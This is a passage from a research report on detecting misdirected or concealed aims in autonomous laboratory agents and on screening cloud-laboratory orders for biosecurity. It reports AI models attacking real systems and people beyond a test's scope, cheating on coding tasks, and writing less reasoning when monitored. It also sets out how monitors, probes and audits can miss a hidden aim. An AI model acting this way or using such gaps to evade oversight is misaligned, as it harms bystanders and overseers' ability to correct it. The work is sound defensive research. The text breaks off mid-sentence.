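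Nobody knows how often autonomous laboratories pursue misdirected goals. The closest figures come from OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system monitored tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or fewer than one in 10,000 runs. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real run reached the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. The alert rate may understate the rate of misdirected goals because the monitor could have missed some, but it suggests that an assumed rate of one in 1,000 is not too optimistic.

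A monitor whose alarms are mostly false may be acceptable if each alarm is quick to check. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a laboratory that ran 1,000 campaigns a year would get about 51 alarms, or roughly one a week, and someone could read the decision record each time. False alarms would be a much bigger problem if every alarm stopped the robots and ruined the samples in progress.

In short campaigns, it is hard to keep false alarms rare and still detect a change in time. In a campaign of 40 choices, the CUSUM with a threshold of 4.6 would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. A threshold of 9.2 would bring that well below 0.1%, but detecting a change would take 48 choices on average, which is longer than the campaign. The laboratory could carry the running total over from one campaign to the next. This would help detect an aim that persists in the agent, but not one that disappears along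 with the agent's notes.

Another option is to raise an alarm only when two detectors both flag a campaign. If their false-alarm rates are 5% and 2% and their errors are independent, both will flag a sound campaign only 0.1% of the time. If each independently catches 90% of misdirected campaigns, together they catch 81%, and if one campaign in 1,000 is misdirected, about 45% of joint alarms are true. Real detectors are unlikely to be fully independent. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the scores of the text classifier and the language-model reviewer had a correlation of 0.41, although each caught some cases the other missed. In a laboratory, a single unlogged fault, such as foam in a pipette, could easily cause errors in both.

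A laboratory would also have to show that its false-alarm rate was 0.1%. If a detector raises no false alarms in 100 sound campaigns, the true rate could still be 3% or more. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, the laboratory would need about 3,000 sound campaigns without a false alarm. Few laboratories will run that many, but they could use replays to reach that number. At the Toronto agent's pace, 3,000 replays would take between 500 and 1,200 hours of reasoning, which a laboratory could spread over many copies of the agent if it could afford them.

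## Concealed aims and how to test for them

CUSUM and similar detectors identify changes. If an agent's aim drifts at experiment 30, its first 29 choices show how it behaved before. An agent that picked up a hidden preference during training has it from the first experiment of every campaign, so there is no change point to find.

The agent's own past campaigns and replays are no help as a baseline for detecting a concealed preference, since they contain the same preference. A laboratory can partly avoid this problem by taking its baseline from a different company's model, from an optimiser fitted to the same results, or from random experiments like those Jia and colleagues ran on amines. These sources will also differ from the agent for innocent reasons, so a mismatch is only a reason to investigate further.

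One experiment can also serve two aims. A reaction that tests a promising catalyst for the assigned objective may produce data that the agent wants for another purpose. How much a monitor can learn from the agent's choice of experiments depends largely on whether work on the hidden aim takes the place of experiments needed for the assigned objective.

### Aims that cost budget

An agent that spends every tenth reaction on a hidden aim has fewer left for its assigned objective, and the diverted reactions leave a statistical trace. The low-cost example shows how faint that trace can be. The assigned objective puts 70% of choices in the low-cost region. Suppose a diverted choice always falls outside it, and call the diverted share d. Then

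share of choices inside the region = 0.7 × (1 − d)

With a 10% diversion, the share falls from 70% to 63%. The average gain in the logarithm of the odds, calculated as before, is

0.63 × ln(0.63 / 0.70) + 0.37 × ln(0.37 / 0.30) ≈ 0.0112 per choice

Starting from even odds, the monitor needs a total of about 4.6 to reach 99 to 1, which takes about 410 choices.

| Share of choices diverted | Share inside the region | Choices needed on average |
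|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | About 48 |
| 10% | 63% | About 410 |
| 1% | 69.3% | About 40,000 |

A diversion one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as long to detect because the monitor has to distinguish the shortfall from chance. In 400 choices, the assigned objective predicts 280 inside the region, and chance typically moves that number by about 9. A 10% diversion lowers the count by 28, enough to stand out from that variation, while the drop of about 3 from a 1% diversion is lost in it.

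Most real campaigns are too short for this test. In the Toronto campaign, which had 20 injections, the agent would have to divert nearly half of its measurements before a monitor could typically reach odds of 99 to 1. If each plate counts as one choice, GPT-5's 480 plates at Ginkgo would be just about enough to reach those odds for a 10% diversion.

The calculation also assumes the 70% is exact. A 1% diversion lowers the share by only 0.7 of a percentage point, and estimating the baseline to within half of that would take about 66,000 ordinary choices. Over so many experiments, the reagents, the instruments and probably the agent itself would have changed. In practice, a monitor that watches only this region can't detect a 1% diversion.

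A more specific measure makes diversion much easier to detect. Suppose the diverted experiments all use one unusual solvent, which the assigned objective would require only 5% of the time. A monitor that tracks this solvent needs about 70 choices to establish a 10% diversion and about 5,100 to establish a 1% diversion. But someone must first think to track that solvent, and a monitor that tracks every solvent will raise more false alarms.

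### Aims that cost nothing

Suppose catalysts F and G score equally under the assigned objective, and the agent secretly prefers F. It can pick F without lowering its score. If it picks F in ten ties out of ten, a monitor can be fairly sure that it isn't tossing a coin, since a coin would give that result only once in 1,024 tries. But the assigned objective doesn't require a random choice, and an honest agent might always take the first option on the list, as Agent Laboratory tended to do with its datasets.

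In other cases the overlap is complete, as when the agent has to measure every compound in a library and so makes the same measurements whatever it hopes to learn from them. The likelihood ratio for each choice is 1, so 40,000 choices are no more informative than 40. This is the identifiability problem again, but here the laboratory might well care what the agent is aiming for, because an agent that wants F to win could do no harm during the screening and then recommend F for an expensive follow-up on thin evidence.

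For aims like these, the monitor needs either to find evidence outside the series of choices or to change the options so that the two aims lead to different choices.

### Comparing stated reasons with choices

A stated reason usually implies something about the agent's other choices, and a reviewer can check whether that implication holds. Suppose the hypothetical agent ranking six catalysts aims for one of them, catalyst F, to come top. The design has ten conditions for each catalyst, so there are 60 gaps to fill at the start. The agent runs 12 experiments and writes each time that it is filling a gap, which is always true. But six of the 12 are for catalyst F, even though every catalyst started with the same number of gaps.

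If the agent's only reason was to fill gaps, and it picked among the 60 gaps at random, catalyst F would get six or more of the 12 experiments in about one campaign in 390. If nobody suspected F beforehand, the fairer figure is about one in 65, because any of the six catalysts could have stood out. That justifies asking the agent about F or checking the reagent shelf, since F's gaps may simply have been the cheapest to fill. The check needs a reason for each experiment, and GPT-5's notebook entries gave reasons only for whole plates.

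The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made a related comparison after a test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went wrong in July 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, the model tried to attack real people who had no part in it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that the targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

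A laboratory could use the same technique on much milder questions. It could ask a fresh copy of the agent which of three wells would best serve the objective, then compare the answer with the well the agent chose during the campaign. A consistent difference would need an explanation, which may simply be that the copy lacks some of the history.

Comparing an agent's report with its code can also be useful. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes programming tests in which Claude Fable 5.2 reported slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. Automatic graders had marked some runs as cheating, but the model seemed honest at first reading, and the marks looked like grading errors until the runs were inspected more closely. In a laboratory, a monitor could compare the temperature in the agent's notes with the one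 in the command it sent.

An agent's written reasons may leave out what decided its choice. AISI tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, ifeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model. Choosing among three wells is probably easier than that, so an agent could decide for reasons that never appear in its notes. ifeng Tech also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so a laboratory that announces its monitoring may get notes with less reasoning in them.

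### What a reading of the logs established after four incidents

The most thorough published attempt to work out a model's aims from its logs is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told to retrieve a piece of secret data from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the access open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5's run contained 1,881 actions.

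Anthropic mainly reviewed the models' actions and the reasoning they wrote along the way. It concluded that the models had been reckless, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and that they had interpreted evidence in ways that suited them. It found no attempt to conceal evidence of their actions and no goal beyond the assigned task. In this report's terms, the models pursued the assigned objective by unacceptable means.

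In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote.

In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while during the incident the model clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1%. The model could recognise the evidence, but the long run of earlier actions seems to have biased how it read new results.

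The finding of no concealment is stronger for Mythos 5's actions than for its beliefs. Its actions were all in the transcript, and nobody found an attempt to hide them. When the researchers paused the transcript and asked the model whether it might be doing real harm, it acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time by default and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. When pressed further, it gave contradictory answers, so they can't all have been honest reports of what it believed. But Anthropic did not find evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

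The finding also doesn't cover the UK incident, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separately. Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A later search started with about 481 million transcripts, selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and used Claude to review those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. These incidents had definite markers to search for, such as public web addresses. A hidden preference for one catalyst has no such marker, because every experiment that serves it is permitted and takes place in the right laboratory.

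### Auditing models with a planted objective

Without a confirmed case of concealment, it is hard to know whether a method would detect one. Researchers have therefore trained models to have a hidden objective and asked other people to find it. In these audits, the language models answered questions or wrote text but did not choose experiments.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of concealed aims. The researchers trained a model to give whatever answers it had learned would score well with reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. The model learned what these programs supposedly favored from invented documents. Some of the documents said that recipes with chocolate scored higher, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. It also learned not to reveal its objective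 when asked.

Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then had three days to investigate, and three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions and read its replies. A laboratory that rents a commercial model has much the same access as the fourth team. With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%.

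Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same problem to an AI investigator. A single investigation found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

AISI ran a game with a different kind of secret, in which some of the models deliberately performed below their ability. The investigators could not reliably tell these models from honest ones. AISI used the game to evaluate ten detection methods.

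These success rates determine how much a clean audit should reassure a laboratory. Suppose a laboratory initially puts the chance that its agent has a concealed aim at 1 in 100, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the agent has a concealed aim is as follows.

| Share of concealed aims that the audit would find | Chance of a concealed aim after a clean audit |
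|---|---|
| 75% | About 1 in 400 |
| 42% | About 1 in 170 |
| 13% | About 1 in 115 |

The weakest audit barely changes the laboratory's view. Nobody knows which row applies to a review of experiment logs. A laboratory could find out by instructing some agents to promote one catalyst, mixing their logs with those of ordinary campaigns, and counting how many the reviewers identify. This would take few resources on archived data, but an agent instructed to favour a catalyst may behave differently from one that learned the preference in training.

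Outside reviewers of Anthropic's safety claims also questioned what its methods would detect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argued that severe misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. It listed among its limitations that the models might be better at covert action, and more aware of being tested, than Anthropic believed. In October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

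The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but METR reports no redactions and no change to the conclusions. The review concerns catastrophic risk from general-purpose models, a very different problem from a biased ranking of catalysts. Still, Anthropic can read its models' reasoning, examine their internals and rerun their decisions. If METR doubts that even this access would reveal a greater danger, a laboratory with only a log should be modest about what its monitoring could rule out.

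### Probe experiments

A laboratory can use a probe experiment to present the agent with a revealing choice instead of waiting for one to arise. The probe offers options that rank differently under the assigned objective and a suspected rival. To pursue the rival, the agent must then choose an option that serves the assigned objective less well, which it normally would not have to do.

Suppose the agent's assigned objective is to find the best catalyst, but laboratory staff suspect it is aiming for F to rank first. They ask the agent to pick the next measurement from three wells. The values below are invented, on the same kind of scale as the earlier acquisition scores.

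| Well | What it holds | Value under the assigned objective | Value under the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catalyst G at a promising untested temperature | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | Catalyst H under a moderately promising condition | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | Catalyst F again, at the temperature where it did best | 50 | 70 |

Well 1 could reveal that G is better than F, which is useful under the assigned objective but undesirable under the rival objective. Well 3 would provide little information, but a repeat that happened to come out high might raise F's average. The noisy-choice model, with β = 0.1, converts these values into choice probabilities.

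| Choice | Probability under the assigned objective | Probability under the rival | Likelihood ratio for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well 1 | 67% | 9% | 0.14 |
| Well 2 | 24% | 24% | 1 |
| Well 3 | 9% | 67% | 7.4 |

If the odds start even, one choice of well 3 makes them about 7 to 1 in favour of the rival. A second, in a fresh probe of the same kind, makes them about 55 to 1. Choosing well 2 changes nothing, and choosing well 1 cancels one choice of well 3. If the agent really does favour F, the average gain in the logarithm of the odds is

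0.67 × 2 + 0.24 × 0 − 0.09 × 2 ≈ 1.15 per probe

so about four probes would bring the odds to 99 to 1. Ordinary choices in the low-cost example took about 24, even when the agent had completely stopped caring about cost.

The number of probes needed depends heavily on β, which the laboratory has to estimate from ordinary campaigns. If the agent is much more erratic, with β = 0.02, the same test takes about 87 probes. Even four probes would use a fifth of a budget of 20 injections, which is a good reason to run them as replays on archived data.

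It would be a mistake to replay one probe to 50 fresh copies of the agent and multiply all 50 ratios. If the agent thinks well 1 is contaminated, every copy will avoid it for the same innocent reason, and the odds will still become absurdly high. Repeating one probe shows how reliably the agent makes that choice. To learn why, the laboratory has to vary the wells, so that F is sometimes the sensible option, and put other catalysts in F's place.

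Another test is to hide the chemicals' names from the agent. If it sees only codes such as C1 to C6, it can't favour F unless it works out which code is F. If its preference for F disappears when the names are hidden, that preference must have come from what the agent knows or wants about F, not from the measurements. The test can't show whether the cause was knowledge or a concealed aim, because a good chemist would also use the names.

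No published study appears to have used probes to look for a concealed aim in a laboratory agent. The closest tests are in Anthropic's September assessment, where researchers edited a transcript at a chosen point, ran the model from there and recorded what it did next. Just before Mythos 5 committed to an attack, they added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. Someone reading only the original transcript could not have known that the evidence would change the model's stated belief without changing its choice. The model did stop the attack when the researchers inserted a line that left no doubt the target was real, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

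In another of these tests, the researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. A laboratory that runs its probes only at the start of a campaign, just after the agent has read its objective, could therefore get results that are too favourable. Running some of the probes after the agent has built up a long history would be better.

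### When the agent suspects a test

A probe is useful only if the agent chooses as it would in a real campaign, but recent models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. ifeng Tech reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

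A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure from Anthropic that comes closer to showing an effect on behaviour. Investigators with tools for reading Mythos 5.2's internal state examined transcripts of its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a choice Mythos 5.2 made, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

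peralice measured an effect directly, in a programming task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it did so in 7%. The same line made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Tasks of this kind, known as honeypots, are also controversial as evidence. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed experts who disagreed about whether the results of such tests are meaningful.

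If a laboratory agent behaved like this, probes would be much less informative. Suppose an agent that favours F recognises four probes in five and, in those, picks wells according to its assigned objective. A monitor that allowed for this would need about 71 probes, instead of four, to reach odds of 99 to 1. A monitor that didn't would see mostly choices of well 1 and become more confident that the agent was honest.

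A possible reply is that a replay of real archived data looks less artificial than a written scenario. The chromatograms have real noise, some injections fail for ordinary reasons, and the results don't lead up to a temptation. No one seems to have tested this conjecture on a laboratory agent. The September assessment contains evidence for and against it. Copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the real results as real when they saw them one by one, which suggests that authentic data can look authentic. But the model that received those results during the incident had begun in a simulated setting, and it mostly described them as part of a simulation. Real data may not be enough if the rest of the situation suggests a test.

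An agent that checks the time could also recognize a replay, because the result of an injection that takes 15 minutes on the instrument comes back from an archive in seconds. A laboratory could measure how well the agent recognizes replays by giving fresh copies of it 200 histories, half from live campaigns and half from replays, and asking which are replays. Guessing would give about 100 correct answers, and more than about 114 would suggest that the agent can tell them apart. A score near 100 would be encouraging but not conclusive, since the agent might suspect a test without saying so.

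The other option is to put the probe in a real campaign. The three wells would exist, the measurement would count towards the ranking, and the laboratory would use the result, so the only difference from ordinary work would be that somebody chose the wells carefully. Each probe uses an injection, and an agent that suspects tests everywhere may suspect this one too.

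## Reading requests across orders in cloud laboratories

A laboratory that runs its own agent can read the agent's notes, replay its decisions and test it with probes. A cloud laboratory usually can't, because the agent belongs to a customer. The provider has the log of what its machines did, but the customer keeps the objective, the prompt and the reasoning.

*Cloud labs and other new actors in the biotechnology ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the usual process for ordering an experiment. The customer creates a profile with personal details, an affiliation and a means of payment, plans the experiment in the provider's software and may ship samples. While the machines run, the customer can often see the data and change the instructions. The customer then downloads the results. An agent with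 the customer's login could do all of this except ship the samples.

The table takes the eight fields that a monitor needs and gives what a typical provider would hold.

| Field | What the provider holds |
|---|---|
| Objective in force | At most a short project description |
| Options considered | Its own stock and instruments, but not the agent's list of candidates |
| Evidence available | Results from its own machines |
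| Choice | The full request |
| Stated reason | Usually nothing |
| Rejected proposals | Requests that its own software refused |
| Model version and prompt | Nothing |
| Human interventions | Those of its own staff |

(Ginkgo knew much more about GPT-5's campaign because it was a partner in the research.)

Suppose a customer's agent orders 30 reactions, 20 of them with catalyst F. The agent may have a hidden preference for F, but the customer may also have asked for F or be testing the other catalysts in its own lab. The provider can't calculate a likelihood ratio without knowing the assigned objective, so it is unlikely to detect a misdirected goal of this kind. It can still decide whether it is willing to do the work, and it can ask the customer about the 20 reactions.

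The provider's log is still valuable to the customer, who can compare it with the agent's own notebook.

### Three checks on a request

A provider can check whether a request will run, whether it is physically safe and whether its purpose is acceptable. A request can pass any two of these checks and fail the third.

| Check | A request that fails | What the provider needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Will it run? | Measure a sample before it is in the instrument | The instruments and the order of steps |
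| Is it physically safe? | Heat a sealed vial until it bursts | The materials, equipment limits and current conditions |
| Is the purpose acceptable? | A well-planned step towards a weapon | The customer, the whole workflow and related work |

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, does the first check well. Its agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, reports that the work appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, AutoDNA tests the generated code in a simulation before any instrument runs it. An earlier preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes a program for a genetic test that left out the step of moving the reagents, so the instruments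 would have heated and measured empty wells. One of the agents found the gap by comparing the code with descriptions of how the instruments work, and added the missing step.

Code that runs correctly can still be dangerous. *Safe-SDL* (2026) calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" and proposes that software should reserve the equipment, simulate the request and test it against safety limits before acting, with an audit trail throughout. A further safeguard, the control barrier function, adjusts commands while the experiment runs. Suppose a sample must stay below 110 °C, and the controller allows it to warm by 0.1 °C per minute for each degree remaining. At 90 °C the fastest permitted rate is

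0.1 × (110 − 90) = 2 °C per minute

and at 105 °C it is 0.5 °C per minute. If the agent asks for 5 °C per minute at 90 °C, the controller reduces this to 2. A log of the heater alone would then make the agent look cautious, so the provider has to record both the rate that the agent requested and the rate that the controller allowed.

Neither check covers the purpose of the work. The same instruments, temperatures and volumes can be used for a medical test or for something harmful. James Zou made this point in a commentary on AutoDNA in *Nature*, which Turner quotes: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." He called for laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks also questioned whether AutoDNA had enough human oversight. Haibo Chen, one of its developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and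 biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments.

AutoDNA also shows why a provider should keep the original request as well as the commands. 江 reports that storing data in DNA and reading it back took 11,382 hardware operations, and hardly any of them would reveal the purpose on its own. The system can also serve several users at once. One agent writes each program as if it had the instruments to itself, and another merges the programs into a schedule. If a heater is busy, the agents rewrite the step for a different instrument that can hold the same temperature. Wu and colleagues report that running similar procedures in parallel cut the total time in one test from about 1,435 minutes to 399. But the laboratory's device log mixes different customers' work, and the scheduler made some of what look like choices in a customer's program.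 Each command therefore needs a link to the request it came from and a note of anything the scheduler changed.

### From one step to a customer's history

Companies that make DNA to order have screened orders for dangerous purposes for years, mainly by comparing each sequence with lists of sequences of concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. But *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the current list-based measures as uneven and recommends a standardised system.

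A cloud laboratory needs broader screening than checks on synthetic DNA orders, because it runs whole experiments, some of which involve no synthetic DNA. A single step, such as heating a sample or copying DNA, is nearly always harmless, and the purpose of an experiment depends on how its steps combine.

Mathew, in *OmnyraCloud*, built a prototype that screens a whole workflow. It first converts the request into a standard list of operations, materials and organisms. A language model then classifies each step separately, and a further call to the model considers all the steps together and infers what the workflow is meant to achieve. The model scores the workflow from 0 to 5 on five dimensions:

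- the capability that the work would create
- the materials
- the combination of steps
- how plausible a harmful intent is
- any DNA sequences

For each score, the model receives relevant passages from a small library of biosecurity papers and rules. Another program compares the sequences with known dangerous ones. The overall score is the highest of the five, and the tool flags anything that scores 3 or more. A workflow with scores of 1, 1, 4, 0 and 1 would therefore go to a reviewer, although its average is 1.4. Finally, the model writes a critique of its own reasoning for the reviewer to check, but this doesn't change the scores.

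OmnyraCloud judges each request in isolation, and Mathew lists linking requests as future work. A provider that wanted to screen a customer's history could follow these steps when a new request arrives:

1. Identify the customer and the person who authorised the agent to place orders.
2. Trace each sample to the earlier orders that produced it or used it.
3. Retrieve those orders, including any that the provider refused.
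4. Judge the combined work as if it were a single workflow, and compare it with the purpose the customer gave.
5. If the combination raises a concern, send it to a biosafety reviewer before anything runs, and log the decision.

Reading requests across orders could also help reveal a misdirected agent. One order for three repeats of catalyst F is unremarkable, but ten in a row from a customer that said it was comparing six catalysts would justify a message to the person in charge, who may not know what the agent has been ordering.

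The steps depend on records that a laboratory might not otherwise keep. A login isn't enough to identify who made a request, since several people and agents may share one account. The authorisation record should name the person who gave the agent permission and state what that permission covers, such as a budget and a type of experiment. Without this record, a provider can't tell whether an odd request came from the customer or only from the customer's software.

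Sample lineage keeps the number of comparisons manageable. A customer with 200 orders has

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900

possible pairs of orders. If a screen wrongly flagged one pair in 1,000, it would raise about 20 false alarms for this customer alone, and larger combinations would add many more. If each order shares material with at most three earlier ones, there are no more than 600 pairs to examine, and fewer than one false alarm on average. The cost is that orders can be related without sharing any material, so a provider might also compare orders with similar stated purposes.

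The retention period sets how far back the provider can look. If the provider deletes order details after six months, it can't compare a request in September with one from January. It could delete raw instrument files sooner than other records, since they take up the most space and are often the most commercially sensitive. A short record of who ordered what, with which samples and on whose authority, would support most of the five steps.

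### How well the screens work

OmnyraCloud's results were perfect, but Mathew tested it on only five protocols, three concerning and two harmless, and chose them without anyone else. With so few protocols, a screen that caught only 37% of concerning ones would still catch all three about one time in 20, and a screen that wrongly flagged 78% of harmless ones would clear both about as often. One of the harmless protocols, a routine gene-editing experiment, scored 2, just below the threshold.

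The sequence-screening program flagged only one of the three concerning protocols, so judging the whole workflow improved on sequence screening alone. But because all three protocols contained DNA sequences, the test didn't include a dangerous workflow with no synthetic DNA, the case Mathew gives as a main reason for building the tool.

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) reports larger tests of a related tool, which checks plans for editing the human genome before they reach a laboratory and allows each plan, refuses it or sends it for review. The tool doesn't screen orders to cloud laboratories. Ali and colleagues tested a classifier for hazardous genetic material, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous sequences. It caught 72% of the stand-ins (95% confidence interval 43–89%) and wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless sequences. At those rates, if one request in 10,000 were dangerous,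 a screen would raise about 150 false alarms for every correct one. The released software uses a simpler method than this classifier, so the 72% isn't a measurement of the tool a laboratory would install.

BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans are independent, the true refusal rate is probably below about 1%. However, all 288 came from three templates, and Ali and colleagues calculate that the rate could be as high as 63% if only the templates count as independent.

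The tool also has a monitor that links requests within a session, the closest these studies come to screening across orders. It caught the multi-request attacks that Ali and colleagues had built it to detect. That is a reasonable first test, but it shows little about how the monitor would handle patterns its developers hadn't thought of, or orders spread over a year.

Ali and colleagues found that language models didn't reliably judge raw biological sequences, which is a good reason to leave sequences to specialised software. This doesn't refute OmnyraCloud, whose model mostly reads descriptions of experiments. Both tools rely on an accurate description of the work, so a provider would still have to verify customers and check the samples that arrive.

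Turner argues for testing the complete system, with agents that take actions instead of only writing text, to see whether screening stops prohibited experiments before they run. A provider could do this safely by marking harmless requests as prohibited for the test.

### How many cloud laboratories, and how much risk

Estimates of the number of cloud laboratories vary widely. The writer Rob Reid puts the number at dozens, perhaps a hundred. A 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND identified 15 cloud-laboratory organisations worldwide, but most appear to be private platforms that outside scientists can't use. A stricter count includes only a handful of commercial services, among them Emerald Cloud Lab and Ginkgo. The estimates differ partly because there is no generally accepted definition, as Brockmann and colleagues note, and some people use "cloud laboratory" and "self-driving laboratory"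 interchangeably.

The size of the risk is also in dispute. The main worry is that a cloud laboratory could supply equipment and practical skill to somebody who has neither. Brockmann and colleagues consider this concern real but limited. A cloud laboratory could help someone develop and test a weapon, but producing it in quantity and making it usable would remain major obstacles. Customers still need laboratory experience to define experiments well and work out why they fail, and there are many tasks the robots can't do.

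Business practices add another barrier. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and new customers generally have to work with the provider's staff to adapt an experiment to its machines. Those staff are likely to ask what the experiment is for.

Research on AI assistance supports a similar conclusion. In a randomised study of 153 people reviewed by Chan and colleagues, access to language models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' performance on laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, however, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. According to another analysis, the laboratory results shouldn't be read as reassuring, and the need for hands-on skill is overstated.

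The present risk from cloud laboratories therefore looks fairly small, but partly because they are awkward to use. AutoDNA's developers want non-experts to be able to request experiments in ordinary language, which would remove some of that awkwardness, along with the conversations that now act as an informal check. AutoDNA hasn't reached that goal yet. Turner points out that people built and configured it, prepared the reagents and dealt with some equipment failures, and that its demonstrations didn't involve living cells or animals. The *Nature* paper also doesn't measure how much AutoDNA would help a novice.

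### What the rules require

The rules on customer screening mostly concern the sale of DNA. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework set out how suppliers should screen orders and customers, and tied federal research funding to buying from suppliers that do so. It defines cloud laboratories, but its main test is still which DNA sequence is ordered. A May 2025 executive order called for a revised version. The UK's screening guidance, also from 2024, is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require checks on sales of higher-risk biotechnology products.

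Export controls apply to cloud laboratories more directly, but their coverage is limited. Brockmann and colleagues examine how the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, would apply at each stage. A customer who ships a listed pathogen or chemical to a laboratory outside the EU may need an export licence, and so may a provider that ships a product back. Sending data can also count as an export, but most results from a cloud laboratory come from early-stage research and could fall under the exemption for basic science. States disagree about whether letting a foreign customer use controlled software online is an export. Help from the provider's staff in designing the experiment might count as technical assistance, which can require a separate licence.

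Exporters may also need a licence for unlisted items if they know that the items may be for a weapons programme. But Brockmann and colleagues write that, beyond the listed materials, providers have few warning signs to look for. They also question how far providers can verify customers' stated affiliations, and expect such checks to hinder individuals more than states. At least some providers have started screening the types of experiment that customers request.

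The logs could be most useful after something has gone wrong. Automated laboratories record every action, so investigators could use the logs as evidence that a transfer took place without a licence. But in many countries a criminal case also requires proof of intent, and Brockmann and colleagues expect this to be difficult when a person does little beyond writing the initial instructions. If an agent chose the experiments, those instructions might be only a sentence, and the provider wouldn't normally have the agent's reasoning.

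Retention rules don't fit experiment logs well either. The EU regulation requires exporters to keep records of their exports for at least five years after the end of the year of export. US guidance from 2010 recommended that DNA suppliers keep order records for eight years. Neither period was designed for the log of an experiment that used no listed material and sent nothing across a border, so a provider may have to choose its own retention period.

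### Sharing logs between providers

A provider sees only the orders it receives. Sharing logs would give each provider a fuller view of a customer's work, but the logs also contain information that customers pay to keep private. From a list of the compounds a drug company has tested, with the results, a rival could learn which ones to pursue and which to avoid. Customers might leave a provider that shared such a list, and competing providers that exchanged customer information could also breach competition law. A central collection of logs would also attract thieves. Brockmann and colleagues already list the data held by individual cloud laboratories as a possible target of cyberattacks.

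Providers could share only their alarms, which reveal much less, but this could be unfair to customers. Suppose a screen wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless orders and the errors are independent. A legitimate customer with 200 orders would then have a chance of

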